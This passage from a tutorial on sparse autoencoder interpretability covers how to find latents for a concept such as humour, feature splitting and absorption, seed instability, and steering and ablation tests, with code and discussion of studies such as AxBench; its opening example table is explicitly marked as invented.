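The table below shows the format of a completed record. **The latent, its label and all the activations are invented.** The label is "humor and jokes" and the student's reading is "the word 'joke' in any sense". The dashboard maximum is 40, and the pair agreed in advance to count an activation of 4 or more as firing.

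| Sentence | Label predicts | Reading predicts | Activation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He told a joke about two priests. | fires | fires | 31 | both |
| Why did the chicken cross the road? To get to the other side. | fires | silent | 0 | reading |
| A horse walks into a bar. "Why the long face?" asks the barman. | fires | silent | 0 | reading |
| Her stand-up routine was hilarious. | fires | silent | 9 | label |
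| The new parking rules are a joke. | silent | fires | 26 | reading |
| Carrying the piano upstairs was no joke. | silent | fires | 24 | reading |
| The file is called joke_final.txt. | silent | fires | 0 | label |
| The train to Leeds leaves at noon. | silent | silent | 0 | both |

The reading is right on six of the eight sentences and the label on four. They disagree only on the six sentences in the middle, where the reading is right on four and the label on two. If each description were equally likely to be right on any such sentence, one named in advance would still be right on at least four of six about a third of the time. Nine out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since that happens by chance only about 1% of the time. A pair that wants to claim that a label is worse than their reading should therefore write at least ten sentences on which the two disagree.

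The individual misses are more useful than the total. The latent doesn't respond to actual jokes, so "humor" is the wrong name for it, but it responds weakly to "hilarious", which doesn't fit the reading. The file name may have failed because the tokenizer splits it differently, so the pair should print the tokens before drawing any conclusion. A better hypothesis might be "words that describe something as a joke or as funny, in ordinary sentences". To test it, the pair could try "comical", "laughable" and "the joke was on him", and some new jokes that contain none of these words.

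## Finding the latents that go with a concept

Most student projects start with a concept, such as humour. The student has to pick a few candidate latents from the 16,384 or more in an SAE, then run the firing, silence and labelling tests on each one.

### Three ways to search

The quickest way is to search the labels. If a student types "puns" into Neuronpedia, the site lists latents whose labels are close to that word in meaning. This can only find a latent if an explainer model described it in similar terms. For example, latent 9246 of the layer 8 `res-jb` SAE has a label from GPT-3.5 Turbo about the act of searching or looking for something, and one from GPT-4o mini about the word "search". Someone interested in lost keys and missing persons would probably open the page because of the first label, but would pass over it if the site had only the second. Trying several wordings, such as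 "wordplay", "punchline" and "sarcasm", helps, but no wording will find a latent with a wrong label or none.

A student can search without relying on labels by running a text, such as a joke, through the model. The site then lists the latents that are most active on it. But a latent that is active on a joke may have nothing to do with humour. "Why did the chicken cross the road?" is also a question and mentions a bird and a road. Neuronpedia's documentation uses a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations* as an example. When the user ranks the latents by their activation on the title alone, the top result is a latent that fires on "Great".

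Since April 2025, the site has also been able to list the top latents for each token, for one SAE at a time. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a slider that hides latents with a high activation density, because latents that fire on almost everything crowd out the rest. The slider can also hide the latent a user wants. Lin had to raise the density limit to find a latent for words that start with "z", which fires far more often than one for "zebra".

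The third way is to compare texts with the concept against matching texts without it. For each latent $i$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the student computes

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(\max_t f_i(x^{+}_{k,t}) - \max_t f_i(x^{-}_{k,t})\Big),$$

where $x^{+}_{k,t}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ of the text with the concept in pair $k$, and $x^{-}_{k,t}$ is its counterpart in the text without it. The formula uses the peak of each text because most latents fire on only a few tokens. With the model and SAE from the earlier program, and a list `pairs` of jokes and their plain counterparts, this takes a few lines:

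```python
def peak(text):
    _, cache = lm.run_with_cache(text, names_filter=hook)
    return sae.encode(cache[hook])[0, 1:].max(dim=0).values.detach()

score = sum(peak(joke) - peak(plain) for joke, plain in pairs) / len(pairs)
print(score.topk(20))
```

The result depends on the pairs. Northeastern University's project assignment asks for 10 to 20 pairs that differ mainly in the target concept. For legal reasoning, it suggests pairing a prompt that begins "Apply legal precedent to" with one that begins "Ignore legal precedent". Both prompts are about legal precedent, so a latent for law would fire on both and cancel out, and the top latent might be one for instructions to ignore something. For humour, a better pair keeps the question about the chicken and changes the answer from "To get to the other side" to "The farmer had left the gate open".

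With so many latents, some will also seem to match a concept by chance. Suppose 1,000 of them fire in about half of all short texts, funny or not. With ten pairs, about three of the 1,000 will fire in at least eight of the jokes and at most two of the plain texts by chance. With twenty pairs, the chance that any of them meets the same standard (at least 16 jokes and at most four plain texts) is about 3%. Students can search with half their pairs and check the candidates on the other half.

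### The humour exercise

The humour exercise at Northeastern University uses label search. During the 20-minute search, students consider whether each latent is a "clean" humour feature and what doesn't activate it. The class then discusses whether different people found different latents, and whether there are several types of humour latent, such as setup versus punchline or wordplay versus situation comedy. In the 15-minute analysis, each student works out where in a sentence the most promising latent fires and how it differs from similar latents in earlier and later layers.

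The question about position is the most useful because it leads to a prediction that students can test. A latent for punchlines should not activate during the setup. But punchlines come at the end, so a latent for closing quotation marks or final full stops would pass the same test. To tell the difference, students need ordinary sentences with the same form as the jokes. They also have to write new jokes and run them to find out what doesn't activate the latent.

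The exercise doesn't check whether the search misses relevant latents. Every candidate has a label that sounds like humour, so a latent labelled "question and answer" never comes up, even if it responds to most puns. When two students find different latents, they may conclude that the model distinguishes two kinds of humour, but the SAE could have produced the division. The comparison between layers has a similar problem, because each layer has its own SAE. A humour latent that appears at layer 12 but not at layer 8 could reflect a change in the model or a difference between the two SAEs. Running ten jokes and ten plain counterparts during the second part would at least show whether the chosen latent separates them better than the other latents that fire on jokes.

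### Searching by effect on an answer

ARENA teaches students to find latents using indirect object identification, a behaviour that researchers had already studied closely. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. Some of its attention heads detect that "John" is repeated and make later heads attend to it less, and those later heads copy "Mary" to the output.

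The exercise uses SAEs trained on attention outputs because attention heads do this work. Since the correct answer is known, the student can also rank active latents by how much each adds to the *logit difference*, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The student estimates this by multiplying the latent's strength by its direct effect on the difference per unit of strength. A latent with strength 10 and an effect of 0.02 adds 0.2, while one with strength 2 and an effect of 0.5 adds 1.0 and ranks higher. Like a dashboard's logit effects, this ranking leaves out effects that pass through later layers, so latents that help detect the repeated name may score close to zero and still be essential.

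The instructor may have to explain the behaviour first, because ARENA's set on it, 1.4.1, comes after the SAE set, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026).

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), the SAE study behind this kind of exercise, also corrected the accepted view that the model tracked the position of the names. The latents suggested that it tracked whether a name came before or after the word "and". A pair of prompts that replaces "and" can separate the two explanations, but a pair that only swaps the names can't, because in "Mary and John" the first name is also the name before "and".

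Even on this well-studied task, a concept may have no latent of its own. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared SAEs with dictionaries computed from the known properties of each prompt, such as the two names and their order. The SAEs had interpretable latents but were less useful than these dictionaries for controlling the model. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts often split a property with two values, such as which name comes first, into many latents without a clear meaning. When two relevant properties had slightly different strengths, the SAEs tended to learn only the stronger one. Both problems also appeared in small artificial models, so they may not be specific to this task. A search may therefore return many unclear latents, or none, for a property that the model is known to use.

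### Feature splitting

In *feature splitting*, several latents in one SAE divide up a feature that a single latent covers in another, usually smaller, SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words. They found two latents for the letter L in a layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on those that start with capital "L".

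Splitting does little harm if the student finds both latents. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one latent's activations, then on two, three and so on, and measured the F1 score each time. F1 combines specificity $p$ and sensitivity $s$ as $2ps/(p+s)$. They counted a feature as split if adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Two latents did much better than one for L, but a second latent made little difference for N. They found more splitting in sparser SAEs.

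A humour feature might split in the same way into latents for puns, knock-knock jokes and sarcasm. A student who reports only the first as "the humour latent" would find it inactive on most jokes. Before looking for a broader latent, the student can check whether the others fire where the first doesn't, and count a joke as detected if any of them is active.

Gemma Scope makes it easy to look for splits in a wider SAE at the same layer. This program compares latent `i` with every latent in the 65,536-latent SAE:

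```python
wide = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release, "layer_12/width_65k/canonical", device=device)
d = sae.W_dec[i]
cos = (wide.W_dec @ d) / (wide.W_dec.norm(dim=1) * d.norm())
print(cos.topk(5))
```

If one latent has a cosine near 1, the wider SAE has kept the direction. Several moderate values may mean the original latent has split, but the student has to read the dashboards to be sure, because related latents can have similar directions for other reasons.

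### Feature absorption

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A latent seems to represent a general feature but doesn't activate in certain cases where a more specific latent represents that feature instead.

Chanin and colleagues give an example from a layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. Latent 6510 responds to tokens that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Instead, latent 1085 fires, which responds to "short" and its variants. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

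To test whether this affected the model's output, Chanin and colleagues removed latent 1085 on "short" and measured the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing it had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. When they took the "starts with S" part out of latent 1085's direction and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared, so the latent for "short" was carrying the information about the first letter.

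Training favors this arrangement. Suppose the feature "starts with S" has direction (1, 0) and the feature "short" has direction (0, 1). The activation for the word "sun" is then (1, 0), and the activation for the word "short" is (1, 1) because it has both features.

| | "sun" | "short" | Sum of strengths on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | S latent: 1 | S latent: 1; "short" latent: 1 | 2 |
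| Absorption | S latent: 1 | "short" latent: 1.41 | 1.41 |

With absorption, the "short" latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so a strength of 1.41 rebuilds (1, 1) on its own. The encoder row for the S latent can be (1, −1), which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". Both solutions rebuild every vector exactly, but absorption uses one latent instead of two on "short" and has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove the general case, in which the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent includes more of the general direction. Reconstruction checks can't reveal absorption, and the lower L0 would look like an improvement.

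*A is for Absorption* measures the rate of absorption with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. It looks for tokens whose first letter the probe recognises but on which none of the letter's latents fire. Such a token counts as a case of absorption if one other latent matters far more than the rest to the model's spelling and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe got right. The rate rose as SAEs became wider and sparser, and every SAE tested, including hundreds of released ones, showed some absorption. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure excludes cases where several latents share the absorption or where the general latent still fires weakly. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already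 moved the information about the letter to another token.

No Gemma Scope SAE matched the linear probe at identifying first letters. Sparser SAEs tended to have latents with high specificity and low sensitivity, while denser SAEs showed the reverse. The best results came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. The canonical SAEs, chosen for an L0 near 100, may therefore be a poor choice for this kind of feature in early layers.

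First letters are convenient because anyone can check the answer. A student would find it much harder to tell whether an apparent humour latent misses knock-knock jokes because of absorption or because it was never about humour. A more specific latent that fires on exactly the jokes the general one misses would suggest absorption.

*Matryoshka SAEs*, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), are meant to fix this. Training produces several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next larger one. The smallest must reconstruct the activation on its own, so if it includes the S latent but not the "short" latent, the S latent has to fire on "short" too. In a toy test, a standard SAE's general latent stopped firing whenever a specific feature was present, and the nested design avoided this.

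Lin put a Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on Neuronpedia and reported an absorption score of 0.05, where 0 means no absorption, and an average of 1.12 latents per letter. Its latent for words that start with "z" fired on all 427 words Lin took from a Scrabble list. That is strong evidence of sensitivity, but every test word started with "z". A student who repeats the test should add "ozone" and "buzz" to see whether the latent also responds to the letter elsewhere in a word.

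### Units that change with the SAE

The choice of SAE affects more than the splits. A *seed* determines the random numbers that an SAE's weights start from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in another, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions.

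Two SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. Two trained on an MLP in the much smaller Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test, but the closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated label. A student could label that latent correctly and pass every test of the label, while a student using the other SAE would find nothing like it.

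The size of an SAE also matters, because a larger SAE is more complete but its latents aren't more basic. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether SAEs find one complete list of basic features. It used *stitching*, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace latents that were already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. The paper also trained a *meta-SAE* on the decoder directions of another SAE, and found that latents in a large SAE often break down into combinations of simpler ones. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for "Einstein" that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

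Some SAEs vary less between seeds than others. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs trained on an L1 penalty than with TopK SAEs, and earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% overlap in SAEs with fewer latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs gave similar results for two seeds. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs use ReLU and an L1 penalty, so they may be among the more stable, although none of these studies tested them.

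*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reply to the seed results, using 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing under another seed. Most latents reappeared nearly always, and a smaller group almost never. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Taken together, though, the unstable latents covered similar regions of activation space from one seed to the next, so the SAEs were apparently dividing up the same region in different ways.

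This study uses a different model and matching rule from Paulo and Belrose's, so its 75% doesn't contradict their 30%. It is also more useful to students, because its labels helped identify unstable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy from the label alone. A student choosing between two candidates might prefer one that responds to a kind of phrase over one that responds to a piece of a word.

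Leask replies that SAEs may still be useful tools and that researchers can choose a size to suit the task. Matryoshka SAEs help with absorption and splitting, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that they aren't guaranteed to learn the same latents in every training run and that they take more compute to train.

A class usually has SAEs from only one seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between latents across layers may come from that shared starting point. For a more independent check, a student can compare Gemma Scope's layer 12 SAE with the Matryoshka SAE for the same layer by cosine similarity, after confirming that they share a hook point. If the humour latent has a close match in both, it is less likely to be an accident of one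 training run.

### When no latent turns up

A search can fail even if the model represents the concept, because the information may be in the reconstruction error. A wrong label, a bad choice of layer, feature splitting or feature absorption can also make a search fail.

A linear probe can narrow down the cause. The student collects several hundred jokes and plain counterparts, takes one activation vector from each text (for example, at the last token), trains the probe on most of them, and tests it on the rest. A few dozen texts aren't enough, because a probe can almost always separate forty vectors of 2,304 numbers perfectly, even with random labels. For the same reason, only the accuracy on the held-out texts counts. The student then trains a second probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the same vectors.

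| Activations | Reconstructions | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| probe works | probe works | the SAE keeps the information, but spreads it over several latents or hides it through absorption |
| probe works | probe fails | the SAE has lost the information, which is probably in the reconstruction error |
| probe fails | probe fails | no evidence of a linear representation at this layer and token; try others |

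A working probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, a point Chanin and colleagues make about probes in general. Like the paired search, a probe can also pick up on an accidental difference, such as length. When both probes fail, the student can't conclude that the model's activations hold no information about humour. If Gemma reliably completes jokes with punchlines and plain questions with plain answers, its activations must distinguish the two.

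### Practising on data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a search against, but students can check one on synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves. Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation links to two notebooks, one on training SAEs on synthetic data and one on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with 16,384 known features.

The toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, which they also ran in SAELens, is small enough for a first session. They made four features with perpendicular directions in a space of 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the samples and the others in 5% each. Each sample was the sum of the directions present, and the SAE had four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with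 S". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on a mixture of the two directions.

Students can then make the data more realistic. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of feature 0, its latent could still fire weakly when feature 1 was also present. It gave 0.22 for a true strength of 1.00, 0.12 for 0.90, and nothing for 0.75. Absorption also persisted when 5% of the occurrences of feature 1 came without feature 0. The latent for feature 0 then fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present. This matters for humour because few concepts form a strict hierarchy. Most puns are meant to be funny, but some appear in headlines without any joke.

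SynthSAEBench lets students repeat the search at a realistic size. A student can pick one of the 16,384 features, generate samples with and without it, and rank the latents by the difference in their activations, as in the paired search. The student can then compute the best latent's specificity and sensitivity exactly, because the data record which features are present in each sample. If the student trains an SAE with 4,096 latents, the search will fail for some features, because at most a quarter of them can have a latent to themselves. The student can check whether the SAE merged a missed feature with another, split it or left it out.

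An SAE trained with a different random seed is also worth trying. In a synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs recovered the region that a group of related features occupied, but divided it into different latents with each seed, even though the true features stayed the same. These experiments assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, which is only a hypothesis about real models. Because this assumption suits SAEs unusually well, a failure on such data is more informative than a success, which may not carry over to Gemma.

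## Testing a latent by steering and ablation

A latent's label can predict when it fires on new sentences even if the latent has no effect on what the model writes. The tests so far concern only the encoder, which computes the latent's strength from an activation vector and is not part of the model. The model's later layers read the residual stream through their own weights, which may respond to the latent's direction strongly, weakly or not at all. If a latent fires on every joke, Gemma may use its direction to choose a punchline. But the latent may only track something that accompanies jokes, such as a question followed by a short answer, while Gemma uses another direction to choose the punchline.

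To test whether a latent affects a model's behaviour, a student has to change the latent's contribution while the model runs. *Steering* adds the latent's direction to the model's activations, usually on text where the latent is inactive, to see whether the expected behaviour appears. *Ablation* removes the direction on text where the latent is active, to see what the model loses. The two tests can give different results. If several directions carry the same information, ablating one may change little even though the model uses it.

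### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation vector at each token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i.$$

In *clamping*, the student sets the latent's strength to a fixed value $c$, decodes the altered strengths, and adds back the reconstruction error $e$. Since $\hat{x} + e = x$, this comes to

$$x' = \hat{x} + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i + e = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i.$$

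Ablation is clamping with $c = 0$:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Without $e$, the SAE's reconstruction error would obscure the effect of the change, because at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B the error is about nine times as long as an average active latent's contribution.

Adding and clamping differ where the latent is already active. Suppose its strength is 30 on the token "joke" and zero elsewhere. Adding 40 gives 70 on "joke" and 40 on the other tokens, while clamping to 40 gives 40 everywhere. Clamping to 20 weakens the latent on "joke" and strengthens it on every other token.

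Ablating a latent has no effect on tokens where it is inactive, so a student who ablates a humour latent on a plain question will usually get the original answer. Steering with a negative α pushes every token against the latent's direction, even where the latent is inactive, which results in a negative strength that the SAE itself can never produce.

### Part 3 of the humour exercise

In the last 25 minutes of the humour exercise at Northeastern University, students steer with their chosen latent in a Colab notebook. They try α at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 on prompts such as "Tell me about time", "What's a banana?" and "Explain why the chicken crossed the road". They then set α to −1 and check whether the answers get less funny. Including an unsteered answer to each prompt, they generate 18 texts.

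The chicken prompt already invites a joke, so a funny answer to it is weak evidence for the latent's effect. The other two prompts are poor tests of negative steering (α = −1), because a plain answer about bananas contains little humour to remove. "Tell me a joke about a banana" would be a better test.

The coefficients may also be far too small. Later layers rescale the residual vector before using it, so the effect of steering depends on the size of the added vector relative to the residual vector. Neuronpedia gives an average length of 149 for activation vectors at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the effect of a coefficient at that layer if the latent's direction has length one and is perpendicular to the activation.

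| Coefficient | Share of the average length | Change in the vector's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.2° |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.4° |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.8° |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.9° |
| 40 | 27% | 15° |
| 150 | 101% | 45° |

Even the exercise's largest coefficient is below 6.6, the average strength of an active latent at this layer. Unless the notebook rescales the vector, a student could try all five values, see almost no change, and wrongly conclude that the latent has no effect. The lengths of activation vectors vary between layers and models, so students should measure them for the layer and model they are using. With the earlier program, `cache[hook][0, 1:].norm(dim=-1).mean()` computes the average length over one text, excluding the beginning-of-sequence token.

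The latent's maximum activation on its dashboard is a second reference point. If the maximum is 40, a coefficient of 5 is an eighth of the highest strength the latent reaches in ordinary text. A coefficient of 160 is four times the maximum, and it adds a vector longer than the average activation vector. A latent that makes Gemma write jokes only at 160 may be useful for steering, but the result is weak evidence of what the latent does at its natural strengths.

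### Comparing a latent with a contrastive vector

Northeastern's project assignment has students compare two ways of steering. They run their 10 to 20 contrasting pairs of prompts through the model and subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, at early, middle and late layers. They steer with the difference on at least five test examples, both towards and away from the concept. Then they find three to five related latents on Neuronpedia, steer with those, and explain which method works better.

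Comparing a latent's decoder direction with a contrastive vector is fair only if both have the same length. A decoder direction usually has length 1, but a contrastive vector is a difference between average activations and can have any length. If its length is 30, steering with α = 2 adds a vector of length 60 to the residual stream, compared with length 2 for the latent. Students should scale both vectors to length 1, choose the best strength for each on one set of prompts, and compare them on another. They should also report every latent and layer they tried.

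The handout has students consider side effects and how to judge success. Six controls help with both.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random latent from the same SAE, at the same strength | Any latent would have changed the text this way. |
| A random direction of equal size | Any push of this size would have changed the text this way. |
| A difference-in-means vector, which is the contrastive vector above | The SAE added nothing to what a few example pairs provide. |
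| Plain prompting, such as asking for a funny answer | The model can't produce the behaviour at all, so a steering failure is uninformative. |
| Prompts unrelated to the concept | The prompt brought out the behaviour. |
| Blind rating, with the texts shuffled and unlabelled | The rater saw humour because they expected it. |

Students need to compare a latent's effect with the effects of both random directions and random latents. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most of what later layers read, so it probably disturbs the text less than a real latent would. Exceeding the effect of a random direction shows that the latent's direction affects the model in some way, but exceeding the effects of a set of random latents is better evidence that the result is specific to that latent.

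### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale. It used two layers each from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing it. Methods that learn from examples, such as difference-in-means, were trained on these texts and on others without the concept. The SAE method used the latent that Neuronpedia had labelled with the concept.

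Wu and colleagues tested each method on ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests. The steered model wrote up to 128 tokens for each instruction at each of 14 strengths. For an SAE latent, the strength was a factor multiplied by the latent's maximum activation on Neuronpedia. They used five of the instructions to choose the best factor for each concept and reported the score on the other five.

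GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how closely it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}.$$

In one example, steering with a latent labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" made Gemma explain natural selection as if reviewing a successful event. The answer earned 2 for fluency and 1 for each of the other two ratings, so its score, the harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, whereas an ordinary average of 2, 1 and 0 would be 1. This stops a method from scoring well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

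The table gives the average scores for the main methods. LoRA is a low-compute form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns a single direction for detecting and steering a concept.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
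| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent, added | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, clamped | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for three ratings of 1, so the SAE method's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its answers scored zero. Prompting did best of the methods in the table at every layer, but a language model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept, so these weren't the plain requests a student would type. Difference-in-means scored higher than SAE latents on average but won only 59% of the comparisons between them, counting ties as half.

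Wu and colleagues say that the poor result partly reflects the labels, which often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. But they also tried choosing the latent that best separated their labelled examples. This raised the average AUROC for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, where the average score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

### The 2026 reply

*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, a reply by Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026), disputes this result. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and used the tags people had given them as concepts. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent fired. They then measured how well that share predicted each tag, using a version of F1 that penalised false positives heavily and made scores comparable across tags of different frequencies. They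 dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that scored low on a separate measure of influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags.

Each latent was clamped at strengths from 100 to 575 in layers 17 and 32 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with the reconstruction error added back. The lowest strength is 20 times the highest coefficient in the Northeastern exercise. The best strength for each latent was chosen by cross-validation on 20 instructions, and the answers were scored in the AxBench format.

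Some results were convincing. When asked for "good evening" in French, the model steered with an "alcohol" latent answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. This answer was rated 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. When steered with a "China" latent and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

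On several forums, the latents scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA, whose published scores for the 9B model are 0.602 and 0.580. The comparison is approximate because Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores instead of listing them. Prompting still did better. When they tested 100 randomly chosen latents with Neuronpedia labels, the scores were roughly as low as those in AxBench, so the gain probably came from how they selected and labelled latents. Dropping the measure of influence on the output made only a modest difference.

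It is unclear how much of the gain came from better latents rather than easier concepts. Prompting also improved on the Stack Exchange tags, which suggests that a tag like "dinosaur" is easier to work into an answer than many Neuronpedia labels. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's harder concepts, so LoRA might have improved on the tags too. But easier concepts don't fully explain why ratings for the concept alone nearly matched those for prompting. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.

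The two studies also disagree about how AxBench set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all latents, whereas Wu and colleagues say that they chose the best factor for each concept. If Wu and colleagues are right, choosing the strength for each latent can't explain the difference in results. Clamping is also an unlikely explanation, because it did worse than adding in AxBench.

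Some remaining doubts concern the judge and the choice of model. The judge gave a concept rating of 0 to a house drawn out of the word "hypertrophy" for a "training" latent, and to code with a Spanish comment for a "Spain" latent. A small trial with Danish students, who rated some answers more generously than the judge model did, found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different suite of SAEs.

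Both studies can help a student choose a latent. A latent found through its Neuronpedia label will probably steer poorly, while one that closely matches a common topic in labelled text is more likely to steer well. Asking the model to write about the topic will still probably work better than either.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions let researchers measure an intervention's effect exactly, without a judge, from the score the model gives each answer letter. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test whether latents that predict errors also cause them. It tested the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B with Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, on eight datasets, in three prompt formats and four answer orders.

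A classifier using the latents' activations on the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, where chance is 0.5. But a latent can predict errors just by tracking the topic or the position of the right answer. The researchers excluded latents that depended strongly on the answer letter, prompt format, answer order or text, then selected 55 of the rest, mostly because their directions favoured or opposed the correct letter.

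They changed one latent at a time, setting it to zero or its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The *margin* is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the strongest wrong one, so a wrong answer becomes right when the margin rises above zero. Changes on the question and answer-option tokens gave these results:

| | Selected latents | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|
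| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Number of changes from wrong to right | 35 | 8 |
| Number of changes from right to wrong | 36 | 13 |

The selected latents corrected wrong answers about three times as often as random ones, but still fewer than two in a thousand. They also made about as many right answers wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 latent-prompt pairs, since each pair went through five interventions. Raising a latent by larger amounts steadily increased the effect in only about half of the pairs. Adjusted for intervention size, the difference in margin between selected and random latents was clear only on the answer options.

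On the last token of the prompt, random latents moved the margin more than the selected ones did, by 0.237 against 0.154. Latents chosen with an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for finding latents that predict errors, moved it by 1.76 on average but didn't correct detectably more answers. A typical HalluSAE latent was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the other two groups. A student's random latents should therefore fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen one, or the comparison may mainly measure those differences.

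Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the latents influence the models' preferences between answers, but that changing them doesn't reliably correct the models' errors. They changed only one latent at a time, so they couldn't test whether groups of latents cause errors together. They also studied only two layers in each of two small models.

### An experiment on Gemma 2 2B

A student can test whether a humour latent makes Gemma funnier, and whether Gemma needs it to predict jokes, in an afternoon. The experiment uses the base model, layer 12 SAE and joke pairs from the earlier programs. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so the prompts are openings such as "A banana is", "Time is" and "The best way to boil an egg is". The student chooses latent `i` by the search methods in the previous section and prepares vectors of length one:

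```python
def unit(v):
    return (v / v.norm()).detach()

def mean_act(text):
    _, cache = lm.run_with_cache(text, names_filter=hook)
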